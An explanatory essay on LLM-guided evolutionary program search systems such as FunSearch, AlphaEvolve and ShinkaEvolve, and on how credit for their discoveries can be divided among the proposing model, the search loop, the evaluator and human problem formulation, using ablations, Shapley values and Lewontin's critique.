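# How much of a discovery belongs to the model and how much to the search loop in LLM-guided evolutionary systems

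## How a language model and a search loop find programs together

LLM-guided evolutionary systems search for computer programs that solve a problem well. A large language model (LLM), a neural network that writes text and code, rewrites earlier programs. An automatic test runs and scores each rewrite, and another piece of software picks which scored programs go into the model's next prompt. Researchers use these systems on problems where a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in December 2023 and its successor AlphaEvolve in May 2025, and Sakana AI released a related open-source system, ShinkaEvolve, in September 2025. In the slides *FunSearch* (2026), Omar Fawzi, one of FunSearch's designers, describes the approach as now "applied very widely".

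The idea of evolving programs is older than language models. In genetic programming, a computer keeps a population of programs, changes them at random and copies the better ones. The weak point was that researchers had to write the list of permitted edits by hand for each problem, which required knowledge of what a solution might look like, as Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. An LLM can make edits without such a list because it has learned common patterns from a vast amount of human code. Romera-Paredes and colleagues credit Lehman and colleagues with first showing that a language model and a scoring program could improve code in a loop.

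People disagree about how much of a discovery belongs to the model, how much to the software around it, and how much to the people who set up the problem.

### One turn of the loop

FunSearch has the fewest parts, and the best-known problem it has been applied to concerns cap sets. A vector here is a list of *n* digits, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of vectors in which no three lie on a line, meaning that no three add up to zero in every position, counting modulo 3. The task is to find the largest such collection. When *n* is 8, there are only 6,561 vectors, but Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would have to cover about 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities.

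FunSearch searches for a function that helps build the set, rather than for the set itself. People first write a skeleton, fixed code that leaves only this function for the language model to fill in. For cap sets, the function takes a vector and returns its priority. The skeleton adds the vector with the highest priority, removes every vector that would now complete a line, and repeats until none remain. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* shows that the starting function returns 0.0 for every vector. Ties go to the vector that comes first in dictionary order, so even this function yields a valid cap set in eight dimensions, the 2⁸ = 256 vectors that contain no 2. Any larger set has to come from a better priority function.

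The search loop is the code around the model that stores scored programs, chooses which to show next, and repeats. In FunSearch its store has ten separate subpopulations, or islands, and each begins with its own copy of the starting program. A turn opens with a random choice of island, all ten having equal chances. Within the island the loop groups programs into clusters whose members have identical scores on every test input, and it draws cluster *i* with probability

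$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)},$$

where *s* is a cluster's score and *T* is a "temperature" that controls how strongly high scores win. *T* starts at 0.1, sinks towards zero as the island fills, and jumps back to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. These settings are severe. If the scores enter the formula as plain cap-set sizes, a cluster whose set is larger by a single vector is about 22,000 times likelier to come up, even at the highest temperature. Selection inside an island is then close to taking the best every time, and variety has to come from programs that tie for the top score and from the walls between islands. Within a cluster the loop favours shorter programs.

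It draws two programs in this way and builds a prompt from them. The weaker one appears as version 0 and the stronger as version 1, followed by the header of a version 2 with no body. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call this best-shot prompting. The model is meant to spot patterns across the two versions and extend them. The prompt leaves out the greedy procedure and the scoring code, so the model works from little more than two short functions and their descriptions.

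The proposer, the language model that writes new candidate programs, then completes version 2. In FunSearch the proposer was Codey, a model from Google's PaLM 2 family with extra training on code, and it wrote four completions for each prompt. The team did not train Codey further on their problems, and the loop does not change the model, so whatever the system accumulates during a search is kept in the store.

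The evaluator is the program that runs a candidate and returns its score. It inserts the new function into the skeleton, runs the result to build a cap set and counts the vectors. The system discards any candidate that crashes, breaks a rule or exceeds its limits (30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory for cap sets). The others enter the store with their scores, on the island their two parents came from, and can be used in the next turn.

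An island may get stuck on a family of programs that small edits no longer improve, so every four hours the loop ranks the islands by their best program and empties the worst five. It restarts each of these with only the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. This lets a successful idea spread between islands, though only at these resets, and shifts computation away from failing lines of search.

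Fifteen samplers and about 150 evaluators run in parallel without waiting for one another, and the published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. Without the program store and the prompts built from it, the process would be repeated sampling, or best-of-*n*, which draws many samples from one fixed prompt and keeps the best.

### What AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve changed

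AlphaEvolve uses the same cycle but differs in how it carries out the steps. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents the cycle in six lines of pseudocode: draw a parent program and some "inspirations", build a prompt, generate an edit, apply it, run the result, and store it.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proposer rewrites | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Marked blocks in a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language | Marked blocks of a program |
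| Proposer | Codey | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro | A pool of models from several companies |
| Contents of the prompt | Two earlier functions | Several earlier programs with their scores, instructions, optional background such as papers | A parent program, other programs from the archive, scores, written feedback |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands | 150 for its circle packing |

Google DeepMind (2025) describes the faster of the two Gemini models, Flash, as the source of breadth and the stronger one, Pro, as the source of depth. Both usually return edits, each consisting of a passage to find and its replacement, rather than complete programs. The evaluator can test candidates in stages, so that weak ones fail early and use little compute. Novikov and colleagues disclose only that the store's design was inspired by islands and by MAP-Elites, an older algorithm that keeps the best example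 of each of many kinds of solution.

AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, so it makes far fewer calls to the model, but the work per candidate rose. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours testing a single program. At that rate, a thousand candidates would use 100,000 hours, whereas a million cap-set candidates at FunSearch's limit of 30 seconds use at most about 8,300. AlphaEvolve also changed the model, the unit of code, the prompt and the tests together, so comparing the two systems as wholes cannot show which change reduced the number of samples.

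*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) aims to reduce the number of samples further, mostly through changes to the loop. It still has islands, and programs occasionally migrate between them, except for each island's best program. One of its rules for choosing a parent multiplies a term that rises with a program's score relative to the median by 1/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of offspring the program already has. Between two equally good programs, the rule therefore favors the one with fewer offspring. The proposer may make a local edit, rewrite the whole program or merge two programs. A filter then compares the new code numerically with the rest of the island, and if the similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful before the system evaluates the program.

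ShinkaEvolve also learns which models to use. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, shifting requests towards models whose recent edits have greatly improved on the parent program. Periodically, a language model summarizes what has worked so far and adds advice to later prompts.

In some systems the language model also does part of the search loop's work, which makes their contributions harder to separate. In ShinkaEvolve, a language model proposes code, checks it for novelty and writes advice for later proposals. In AlphaEvolve, a model can help write the prompts and can grade qualities, such as simplicity, that are hard to put into a formula. A stronger model may therefore improve selection and scoring as well as proposals.

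Lange and colleagues published the code for ShinkaEvolve, and they complain that most leading systems remain closed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, lists ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source frameworks that followed AlphaEvolve. Outsiders can study the parts of these frameworks and rerun them, which is harder with AlphaEvolve.

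### The parts that could claim credit

Fawzi describes FunSearch as a combination of the LLM's "meaningful creativity", formal verification, the skeleton, and a search paradigm. The list needs two more components to cover AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve as well.

The case for crediting the language model is that it is the only part of the system that writes new code during the search. But the search loop determines which code the model is given, and so which ideas it keeps developing over repeated rounds.

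People supply the formulation, which turns a mathematical problem into something a program can output and an evaluator can score. It includes the skeleton and the choice of whether to evolve a list of numbers, a function that builds the object, or a program that searches for it. Fawzi's slides call a good skeleton "crucial". The skeleton supplies the routine code, so the model doesn't have to write it, and guarantees that any output is a cap set. The skeleton can be thinner with AlphaEvolve, but people still have to formulate the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with the system spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

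People usually supply the evaluator too. It keeps the model's mistakes out of the store and directs the search, because a graded score shows which of two imperfect programs is closer to the goal. Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving out of FunSearch's reach because the task lacks such a score.

The inner optimizer is a numerical search that a candidate program itself carries out when it runs. FunSearch's priority functions don't contain one, since they only rank vectors. But for many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, the candidate was a search program that was given the best construction so far and a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to find a better one. In these cases, the language model wrote the search method, and ordinary numerical computation found the record-setting construction.

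The last part is the budget, which limits the proposals, evaluations, money or time a search may use. The FunSearch team estimated that a search with two million samples would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines and take two days. The result of each run, one independent execution of the whole search, also depends on chance, and for some problems the team made several runs and reported the best. More runs make a record more likely even if no part of the system improves.

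Three groups of discoveries can be used to test these claims. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, where the previous best had 496, and raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with dimension. AlphaEvolve produced search programs that found ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. One of these multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. AlphaEvolve and then ShinkaEvolve found denser packings, including an arrangement of 26 circles in a unit square with a larger sum of radii than any published before.

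### Creative core or interchangeable part

The disagreement over how much the model contributes already appears in the FunSearch paper. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the LLM "the creative core of FunSearch". In the same passage, they report that their results are "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", provided that the model has trained on enough code, and that they deliberately chose a fast model over a slower one with better output. Their discussion plays down the model's role further, describing it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". They say it uses little context about the problem and its suggestions are only marginally better than the programs already in the store. In their account, new knowledge results when the evolutionary algorithm builds on those suggestions.

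Later statements from the same laboratory are mixed on how much the choice of model matters. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) added a note to their announcement, *FunSearch*, saying that general-purpose models had become good enough to replace code-specialized ones. Novikov and colleagues later wrote that FunSearch got "no benefit from larger" models, while AlphaEvolve benefits from the strongest ones.

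A language model can be both "core" to the system and "interchangeable", just as a car needs an engine but several makes may do. The supplement to the FunSearch paper treats whether the choice of LLM is critical separately from whether the system needs an LLM at all. If it needs one but nearly any will do, the credit belongs to something code models have in common, presumably their learned tendency to write the kind of code people write, and little of it belongs to Codey in particular. But the models might also be interchangeable because the loop, given a good skeleton and a million attempts, may need only varied code that runs. The team based its remark about interchangeability on a comparison of Codey with StarCoder, an open model of 15 billion parameters. Both had learned from large bodies of human code, so comparing them cannot settle which explanation is right.

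## How credit can be divided between parts that depend on each other

Choosing between those explanations would require replacing Codey with a proposer that has learned nothing from human code, such as a routine that makes random edits, and leaving the rest of FunSearch unchanged. Rerunning a system with one part removed or weakened is called an ablation. The result depends a good deal on whether the experimenter removes the part or replaces it with something simpler.

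### Removing a part or replacing it

FunSearch can't make a discovery without its language model, which writes every program after the first, or without its evaluator, which provides the scores used to select programs and recognize a record. If a part's credit is whatever would be lost by removing it, each of these parts deserves all the credit. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the same puzzle with a group that earns 1 together and nothing if any member leaves. Each member's contribution is then 1, so the contributions add up to more than the group has to share.

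Removing a part can show that it is necessary. Measuring how much it contributes requires comparing it with a substitute, and the answer depends on the substitute. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, ran both kinds of experiment on software that steers spacecraft. Their proposers choose numbers for a fixed type of controller rather than writing code, and a checker certifies the designs whose behavior it can prove. In the docking task, the score is a proven upper limit on the number of time steps a maneuver takes, so lower is better. Each method had 20 runs of up to 534 proposals each.

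In one search loop, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote about one proposal in eight and random mutation supplied the rest. The loop reached a median of 38.5 steps, compared with 152 for random mutation alone and 52 for a standard method from control engineering. The team later added a numerical optimizer tailored to the same objective, which reached 40, and they detected no difference between it and Astra. The model's contribution is therefore about 113 steps, 13 steps or next to nothing, depending on what replaces it. All three figures are correct, but the first only measures what the model adds to random mutation, while the last is relevant to whether the task needed a language model.

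Jain and colleagues also removed a rule that reserved half the places among the surviving designs for certified ones. The search used only random mutation and ranked designs by simulated cost. With the rule, 515 of 10,120 new designs passed the checker, compared with none without it. The rule was necessary when random mutation was the proposer, but the experiment doesn't show whether a better proposer would have needed it.

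### A ladder of comparisons

For LLM-guided search, the useful substitutes form a ladder from the crudest method to the full system.

| Method | What each new program starts from | What the method brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | A stored program, changed at random with no model | Blind variation |
| Repeated sampling | One fixed prompt to the model | The model's knowledge of code |
| Sequential conditioned sampling | A random choice of earlier programs that ran | Sight of earlier attempts |
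| Keeping only the best program | The highest-scoring program so far | Selection by score |
| Full population | Programs drawn from a varied store | Protection against dead ends |

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) defined the two middle methods that do not select by score during the search. One is repeated sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates a batch of programs, runs them, shows the model a random subset of those that ran successfully, and repeats this for a few generations, sometimes starting over. Both methods still use the evaluator to choose the final answer, so comparing them with a full population measures the value of selecting by score during the search.

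Some steps on the ladder change more than one thing. Random edits usually run inside a loop that keeps the better programs, so moving from random edits to repeated sampling adds a model and removes selection. To isolate the model's effect, an experimenter has to hold the loop fixed and change only the proposer, as Jain and colleagues did. Moving to sequential conditioned sampling lengthens the prompts, so each program takes more compute to generate.

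The prompts can also spoil a comparison, because a hint about what good solutions look like may supply something the loop would otherwise have to find. Gideoni and colleagues therefore gave all their methods similar prompts containing little beyond the problem's specification, and deleted references to improving an earlier solution where there wasn't one.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers most often compare the best score at an equal budget. For *n* candidates with scores *f*(*x*₁) to *f*(*xₙ*), this is

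$$M_n = \max_{1 \le i \le n} f(x_i).$$

The best score never falls as *n* grows, so a comparison at unequal budgets means little. The budget also needs a unit. Jain and colleagues counted proposals, while Gideoni and colleagues allowed each method $20 of model calls per problem. Within that $20 budget, the simple methods finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten because its steps depend on one another. Even with the budget fixed per run, the ranking may depend on the number of runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that the loop that came last on one task after a single run came first after forty.

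Best scores are uninformative when every method reaches the same ceiling. On one of the nine problems that Gideoni and colleagues tried, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods stopped at 0.3521. A better yardstick in such cases is the number of samples needed to reach a target. If each draw succeeds independently with chance *p*, the average wait is 1/*p* draws. To succeed with probability *q*, one needs

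$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

draws. At *p* = 0.01 the average is 100, but a 95 percent chance of success takes about 300.

The remaining yardstick is the share of runs that reach the target. For best-of-*n* it is

$$P(\text{success}) = 1-(1-p)^n,$$

which gives 63 percent for *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 100. With a complicated loop there is no such formula, and researchers have to run it many times and count. They can rarely afford many runs. A system that succeeds half the time will succeed in three runs out of three once in every eight attempts, so a perfect record over three runs is weak evidence. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve once per problem, because running it and the two simple methods cost more than $70 each time. They then estimated how often each simple method would match that run at various budgets. Their error bars cover the luck of the simple methods, but the target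 was also the product of a single run.

Probabilities this small are easier to compare in bits, the usual unit for optimization power. A success chance *p* corresponds to log₂(1/*p*) bits, so 0.01 is 6.6 bits and one in a million is about 20. Multiplying probabilities means adding their bits. As long as success remains rare, drawing *n* samples multiplies the chance of success by roughly *n*, which contributes log₂ *n* bits. A thousand samples contribute about 10 bits and a million about 20, and each further bit requires doubling the number of samples. A part that raises the chance from *p* to *p*′ contributes log₂(*p*′/*p*) bits.

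### Why the loop matters less when the model is better

An invented example shows how the model and the loop affect each other's value. Suppose a result needs five improvements, each building on the last, and the model proposes any given improvement with chance *p*. Sampling from scratch works only if one program contains all five, which takes 1/*p*⁵ draws on average. A loop that stores every improvement only has to find the next one, so it takes 5/*p* draws on average.

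| Chance of each improvement | Draws from scratch | Draws with a loop | Saving from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000,000,000 | 500 | 20 million times |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 50 | 2,000 times |
| 0.5 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 times |

With the weak model, the loop makes an otherwise impossible search feasible in an afternoon. With the strong model, it saves only 22 draws, and a researcher might reasonably not build it. The model's value also depends on the loop. Raising *p* from 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the number of draws by a factor of about 300 million without a loop, but only 50 with one. An ablation of either part will therefore make that part seem to matter little if the other is good.

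The docking experiments by Jain and colleagues partly fit this pattern. The median results of the two leading models came close to their final values after the first batch of eight proposals and then barely changed, while two weaker models improved in steps throughout the run. However, the models were only proposing numerical settings for a single problem, and a strong model that remembered good settings from its training would have produced the same curves.

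The arithmetic assumes that the five improvements are independent and that the chance stays the same from draw to draw. If a model tends to produce the improvements together, because they all belong to a method it has seen before, sampling from scratch takes far fewer draws than 1/*p*⁵. In the extreme case, all five appear together with chance 0.01, and 100 draws are enough with or without a loop.

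Repeated sampling is less likely to succeed when the draws depend on each other. Suppose that half of all runs use a prompt that gives each draw a 0.02 chance of success, and the other half use a prompt from which the model never succeeds. The average chance is 0.01, so the best-of-*n* formula predicts near-certain success after 1,000 draws. The actual success rate is 50 percent, and adding more draws doesn't raise it. Samples from one model and one prompt often resemble each other, so extrapolating from a small sample can be badly wrong.

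The loop can only store an improvement that raises the score. If two of the five improvements raise it only in combination, the model must propose both at once, which takes 10,000 draws at *p* = 0.01 and brings the total to 10,300. If the score rises only when all five are present, the loop has no partial progress to select, and the count returns to ten billion. A stored improvement may also lead to a dead end, which islands and restarts guard against. All these cases depend on how well the evaluator distinguishes partial progress, so some of the loop's apparent contribution depends on the people who designed the scoring.

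### Credit depends on the order

Scores show the same dependence. In the invented table below, the baseline for a strong model is a weak one, and the baseline for the loop is repeated sampling.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0 | 80 |
| Search loop | 60 | 90 |

If the loop is added first, it gets 60 of the 90 points and the model gets 30. If the model is added first, it gets 80 and the loop gets 10. Removing each part separately from the finished system (ablation) credits the loop with 10 points and the model with 30. The other 50 go uncredited because either part could have earned them on its own.

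Lloyd Shapley proposed a way out in 1953, for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game. His method averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could arrive. In the notation of Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, the share of part *i* among *n* parts is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S \ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})],$$

where *v*(*S*) is the score of the combination *S*. In the example, the loop gets (60 + 10)/2 = 35 and the model gets (80 + 30)/2 = 55, which add up to 90. Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of conditions, among them that the shares add up to the total and that parts with interchangeable roles receive equal shares.

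The Shapley value requires a score for every combination of parts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added part. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applied it to the modules of LLM agents, systems in which a model plans and uses tools over many steps. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components. On a question-answering benchmark with a small model, tool access had a share of 0.177 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, while a planning instruction had a share of −0.029, meaning that adding it lowered accuracy on average. Nobody seems to have published a comparable full set of scores for FunSearch or AlphaEvolve, where a single score may require several long searches.

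Shapley shares are also less objective than their uniqueness suggests, because they depend on which parts are listed. Suppose we add the evaluator to the invented example as a third part and give every combination without it a score of 0. The evaluator now gets 53 points, the model 23 and the loop 13. The model and the loop have lost more than half their credit, although only the list of parts has changed and not the experiments. Splitting credit between just "the model" and "the search" is therefore a choice to leave out the evaluator and the formulation.

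### Lewontin's argument

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) criticized attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment, arguing that when causes interact, their effect can't be split into a share for each. He wrote that if two men lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to compare their work, but if one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. Credit for a particular cap set found in a particular search can't be split either, because the model wrote each program in response to programs the loop had chosen.

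Scientists often avoid the problem by dividing up variation instead. They ask how much of the difference in height across a population goes with differences in genes, rather than how much of one man's height comes from his genes. For search systems, the equivalent equation would be

$$Y-\mu = (\bar{Y}_{\text{model}}-\mu)+(\bar{Y}_{\text{loop}}-\mu)+I+e,$$

where *Y* is a score, μ is the overall average, the barred terms are the averages for that model and that loop, *I* is their interaction and *e* is chance. Lewontin objected that the result depends on which genes and environments happen to be in the population, and on how common each is. It describes a particular sample and cannot predict what would happen if someone intervened.

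The invented table illustrates his point. The choice of model accounts for 62 percent of the variation in its scores, the choice of loop for 25 percent and their interaction for 13 percent. If the same researchers instead compared two strong models, which scored 80 and 82 with repeated sampling and 90 and 91 with the loop, the choice of loop would account for 97 percent of the variation, even though the loop is the same and only the models have changed.

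*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) runs into this difficulty. It attributes 41.4 percent of the explained variation in AI agents' success at scientific work to the model's reasoning ability and 1.5 percent to the scaffold, the code around the model that formats prompts and passes on tool results. The study tested three models of very different ability, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only two scaffolds, both fairly simple loops. Scaffolds that differ so little would be expected to explain little of the variation. The paper also concludes that better scaffolds alone cannot repair poor reasoning. Its experiments in which agents received most of a successful attempt to continue from, and still reasoned poorly, support that conclusion better than the 1.5 percent figure does.

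Lewontin argued that geneticists should study the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. In his fruit fly example, the survival curves of different strains cross as the temperature changes, so no ranking of the strains holds at all temperatures. Dividing credit into shares does make sense in the special case where effects are additive, meaning that each difference between genes has the same size in every environment. Liu's data come close to this with the small model, where a sum of five separate effects explained 92 percent of the variation among the 32 combinations. But asking the agent to evaluate its own steps lowered accuracy when the small model had tools and raised it with a model about nine times larger. The drop held up over ten repetitions, while the rise was measured only once.

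Later philosophers have mostly refined the argument. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepted that neither genes nor environment deserves particular credit in a single case. He allowed that one may be responsible for more of the variation across a population, but argued that analysis of variance measures this poorly. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objected that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and the measurable factor behind it. This distinction also applies to language models, because even a sound finding that the choice of model explained a difference in results would not show whether size, training data or something else about the model was responsible.

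Lewontin's argument rules out a universal percentage, but it still allows many specific claims. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) says that a test of a component should specify what the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. In the invented table, replacing the loop with repeated sampling lowers the result by 10 points with the strong model and by 60 with the weak one. Both parts help in every combination tested, and they partly substitute for each other. For a record found only once, the corresponding question is how often the system would find it again on the same budget if one part were replaced with a cheaper one.

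## What changes when the proposing model is swapped

In *Operator Packages, Proposer Strength, and Construction-Family Plateaus in Office-Scale Verified Search*, Ono Filho (2026) ran the same small search loop with three different models.

The loop is a simplified version of FunSearch. By default, it has two islands, requests six new programs per island in each generation and stops after ten generations, for a total of 120 samples per run. Every third generation, the islands pass on their best programs. The default proposer is Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop.

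### Three proposers on one problem

Ono Filho compared the models on a problem called "beat the average". A program outputs a probability for each whole number on a grid. The evaluator then computes how often three numbers drawn from that distribution add up to less than twice a fourth:

$$P[X_1+X_2+X_3<2X_4].$$

The aim is to maximize this probability. The fourth number has to exceed half the sum of the other three, which favors distributions that mix very small values with large ones at several scales. The laptop model's best answer used only 16 numbers and put half the probability on 0, 1, 2 and 3. AlphaEvolve's published value is 0.3890, and the best known value is 0.400695, from a construction by Pierre Bellec and Tobias Fritz.

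| Proposer | Grid of 5,000 | Grid of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.3816 | 0.3561 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.3876 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.3872 | 0.3897 |

The two Qwen models had 600 samples per run. Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, reached 0.3897 within about 100 samples and then made no progress for 17 generations. Ono Filho estimates that Opus 5 passed the laptop model's best score with roughly a twentieth of the evaluated samples.

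Replacing the laptop model with Opus 5 raised the final score by about 0.006 on the smaller grid and by 0.034 on the larger one. The gain was bigger on the larger grid because that grid improved Opus 5's score and lowered the laptop model's. The value of a better proposer therefore depends on the grid size, which a person chose.

The smaller of these differences could be due to chance. Three runs of the laptop model with identical settings and 120 samples ended between 0.3463 and 0.3607, a spread more than twice 0.006. Longer runs may vary less, but each entry in the table comes from a single run, and nobody has estimated how much Opus 5's results vary between runs.

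The result for Qwen3.8-27B is more informative about how the model and the loop work together. Its best program in the opening generation scored 0.351, about the same as the laptop Qwen model's and well below Opus 5's. Its advantage over the laptop model appeared only as the search went on, when it made much better use of the stored programs. By the end, 60 percent of its valid programs had beaten the laptop model's best score. Its best program computed the objective exactly and ran a numerical optimizer on both the probabilities and the positions of the numbers. Ono Filho credits the search with this gain, but no repeated-sampling run tested whether the 27B model would have written such programs without feedback. The 27B model was also allowed 3,000 output tokens per program, compared with 1,400 for the others, which may have helped it write longer optimizers.

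### Extra machinery for a weak and a strong model

Ono Filho also tested three additions to the loop. The first is a notebook in which the model writes up to twelve lines about what has worked, what has failed and what remains open. The next prompt shows these notes with only the best program instead of the top three. The second is a single line in which the model names the main obstacle facing the current best program. The third bans duplicates by listing earlier constructions in the prompt as forbidden and discarding any program that reproduces one.

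The laptop model ran with every combination of these additions on nine problems from AlphaEvolve's public collection, twice per combination. To compare problems with different scales, Ono Filho used the share of the gap between the starting program and the record that a search closed:

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{final score}-\text{starting score}}{\text{record}-\text{starting score}}.$$

On average, the plain loop closed 0.439 of the gap and the loop with all three additions closed 0.635, an improvement of 0.196. The median improvement was only 0.045. Four problems improved by between 0.29 and 0.54, and the other five changed by between −0.03 and 0.05. The average improvement has a nominal *p*-value of 0.023, but Ono Filho had looked at six of the problems before adding the other three, and combining the two stages more cautiously gives about 0.08. The additions plausibly helped the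 laptop model on some problems, but a general improvement of 0.196 is not well established.

Of the three additions, the notebook accounts for the largest part of the average, but none has a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests. In packing 26 circles, where a small change easily makes two circles overlap, the duplicate ban alone cut the share closed from 0.703 to zero. With all three additions, the share was 0.992.

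With Opus 5, the additions made almost no difference. On "beat the average" with the smaller grid, the raw scores were 0.3871 for the plain loop, 0.3866 with the notebook alone, 0.3876 with the duplicate ban alone and 0.3872 with the full set. The range of 0.001 is a little under 1 percent of the gap on this problem. With the additions, the laptop model had gone from 0.181 of the same gap to 0.709. On each of two other problems, Opus 5 reached the same final value with every version of the loop.

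That is some evidence that good models make additions to the loop unnecessary, but the three problems left little room for improvement. In the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points whose smallest triangle is as large as possible, every version reached the reference value. On the remaining problem, they all slightly beat the published result. If a bare loop already reaches the best possible score, additions can't raise it, although they might help the loop get there sooner or fail less often. Ono Filho ran each version only once with Opus 5, so we don't know how often its searches fail. A harder problem, on which Opus 5 stalled early, would be a fairer test of the additions.

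The problem on which they beat the published result is to place 16 points in the plane so that the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between them is as small as possible. Opus 5 wrote the winning method in the first generation, before it had received any feedback. Its program required every distance to be at least 1 and used a standard numerical optimizer to shrink the largest one. Every valid program in the rest of the run arrived at the same value. Ono Filho writes that the loop verified this construction but did not discover it. With the plain loop, the laptop model closed only 0.169 of the gap, but adding the notebook raised that to 0.992. The notebook brought the weaker model close to Opus 5's first-generation result, so a better loop and a stronger model were largely interchangeable on this problem.

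Opus 5 may have recalled the method from its training data rather than worked it out. The problems and much of the literature about them are public, and Ono Filho says that performance on these problems cannot distinguish recall from discovery. If the model did recall the method, some of the credit it would get in an ablation belongs to whoever wrote the technique down.

The study has other weaknesses. It has a single author and has not been peer reviewed, and an AI assistant, also an Anthropic model, wrote and ran the code and drafted the text. Ono Filho chose the nine problems partly because they were easy to check, so they do not represent mathematical search problems in general. But he registered each set of experiments before running it and released every candidate program. The fourth version, from October 2026, corrects earlier claims, including a comparison of proposers that had left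 out the difference in grids.

### Giving the search the missing idea

All three proposers stopped well short of 0.400695. Ono Filho's early explanation was that they lacked the idea behind the Bellec–Fritz construction, which repeats a pattern at many scales. He suspected that language models kept returning to a simpler family of answers. He tested this by giving the laptop model increasing amounts of help, with three runs of 120 samples for each condition.

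| Help given | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3522 |
| A general hint | 0.3326 |
| A description of the construction's structure | 0.3269 |
| A crude program for it, scoring 0.2734 | 0.3584 |
| A better program for it, scoring 0.3742 | 0.3748 |

Describing the structure in words led the model to include the described features in all three final answers, but they scored lower than answers written without any hint. When the search started from a crude program instead, it raised the score by 0.085 and ended slightly above the runs without help. It hardly improved the better program. Three runs per condition are too few for statistical conclusions, and the two programs also started from different scores. Still, in these runs the laptop model was much better at improving code for this idea than at turning a description of it into competitive code.

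A later analysis changed how the hint test should be interpreted. The value 0.400695 is a limit that the construction approaches as the grid grows without bound. Ono Filho's handwritten versions for finite grids reached 0.3850 on a grid of 5,000, 0.3867 on 20,000 and 0.3888 on 4 million. The 27B model's 0.3876 and a later Opus 5 result of 0.3899 are both higher than the handwritten version for the same grid. When Ono Filho inspected the models' answers, he found that they already had the repeating structure, although the automatic classifier registered for the test did not recognize it. The "better program" in the test was a poor version of the idea, scoring 0.3742 where another handwritten version scored 0.3850.

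Ono Filho now attributes the plateau to the grid, which seems largely right but isn't proven. His handwritten versions are not upper bounds, since Opus 5's 0.3899 on a grid of 20,000 beats his own 0.3888 on a grid 200 times larger. How much higher a search could score on either grid is unknown. If the grid does set the limit, the choice of grid also limited how far apart a weak and a strong proposing model could score, and the small differences on the smaller grid partly reflect that choice.

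### Swaps with more runs behind them

*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compares four open models on three problems with far more repetition. It mainly compares 30 search loops, but it also reports each model's results in the same simple loop, which always edits the best program found so far. The scores below are on a percentage scale and give the average best result of five runs.

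| Model | Samples per run | Circle packing | Heilbronn triangles | Autocorrelation inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,600 | 78.4 | 24.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,600 | 93.6 | 56.1 | 96.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 320 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 160 | 97.6 | 89.8 | 94.3 |

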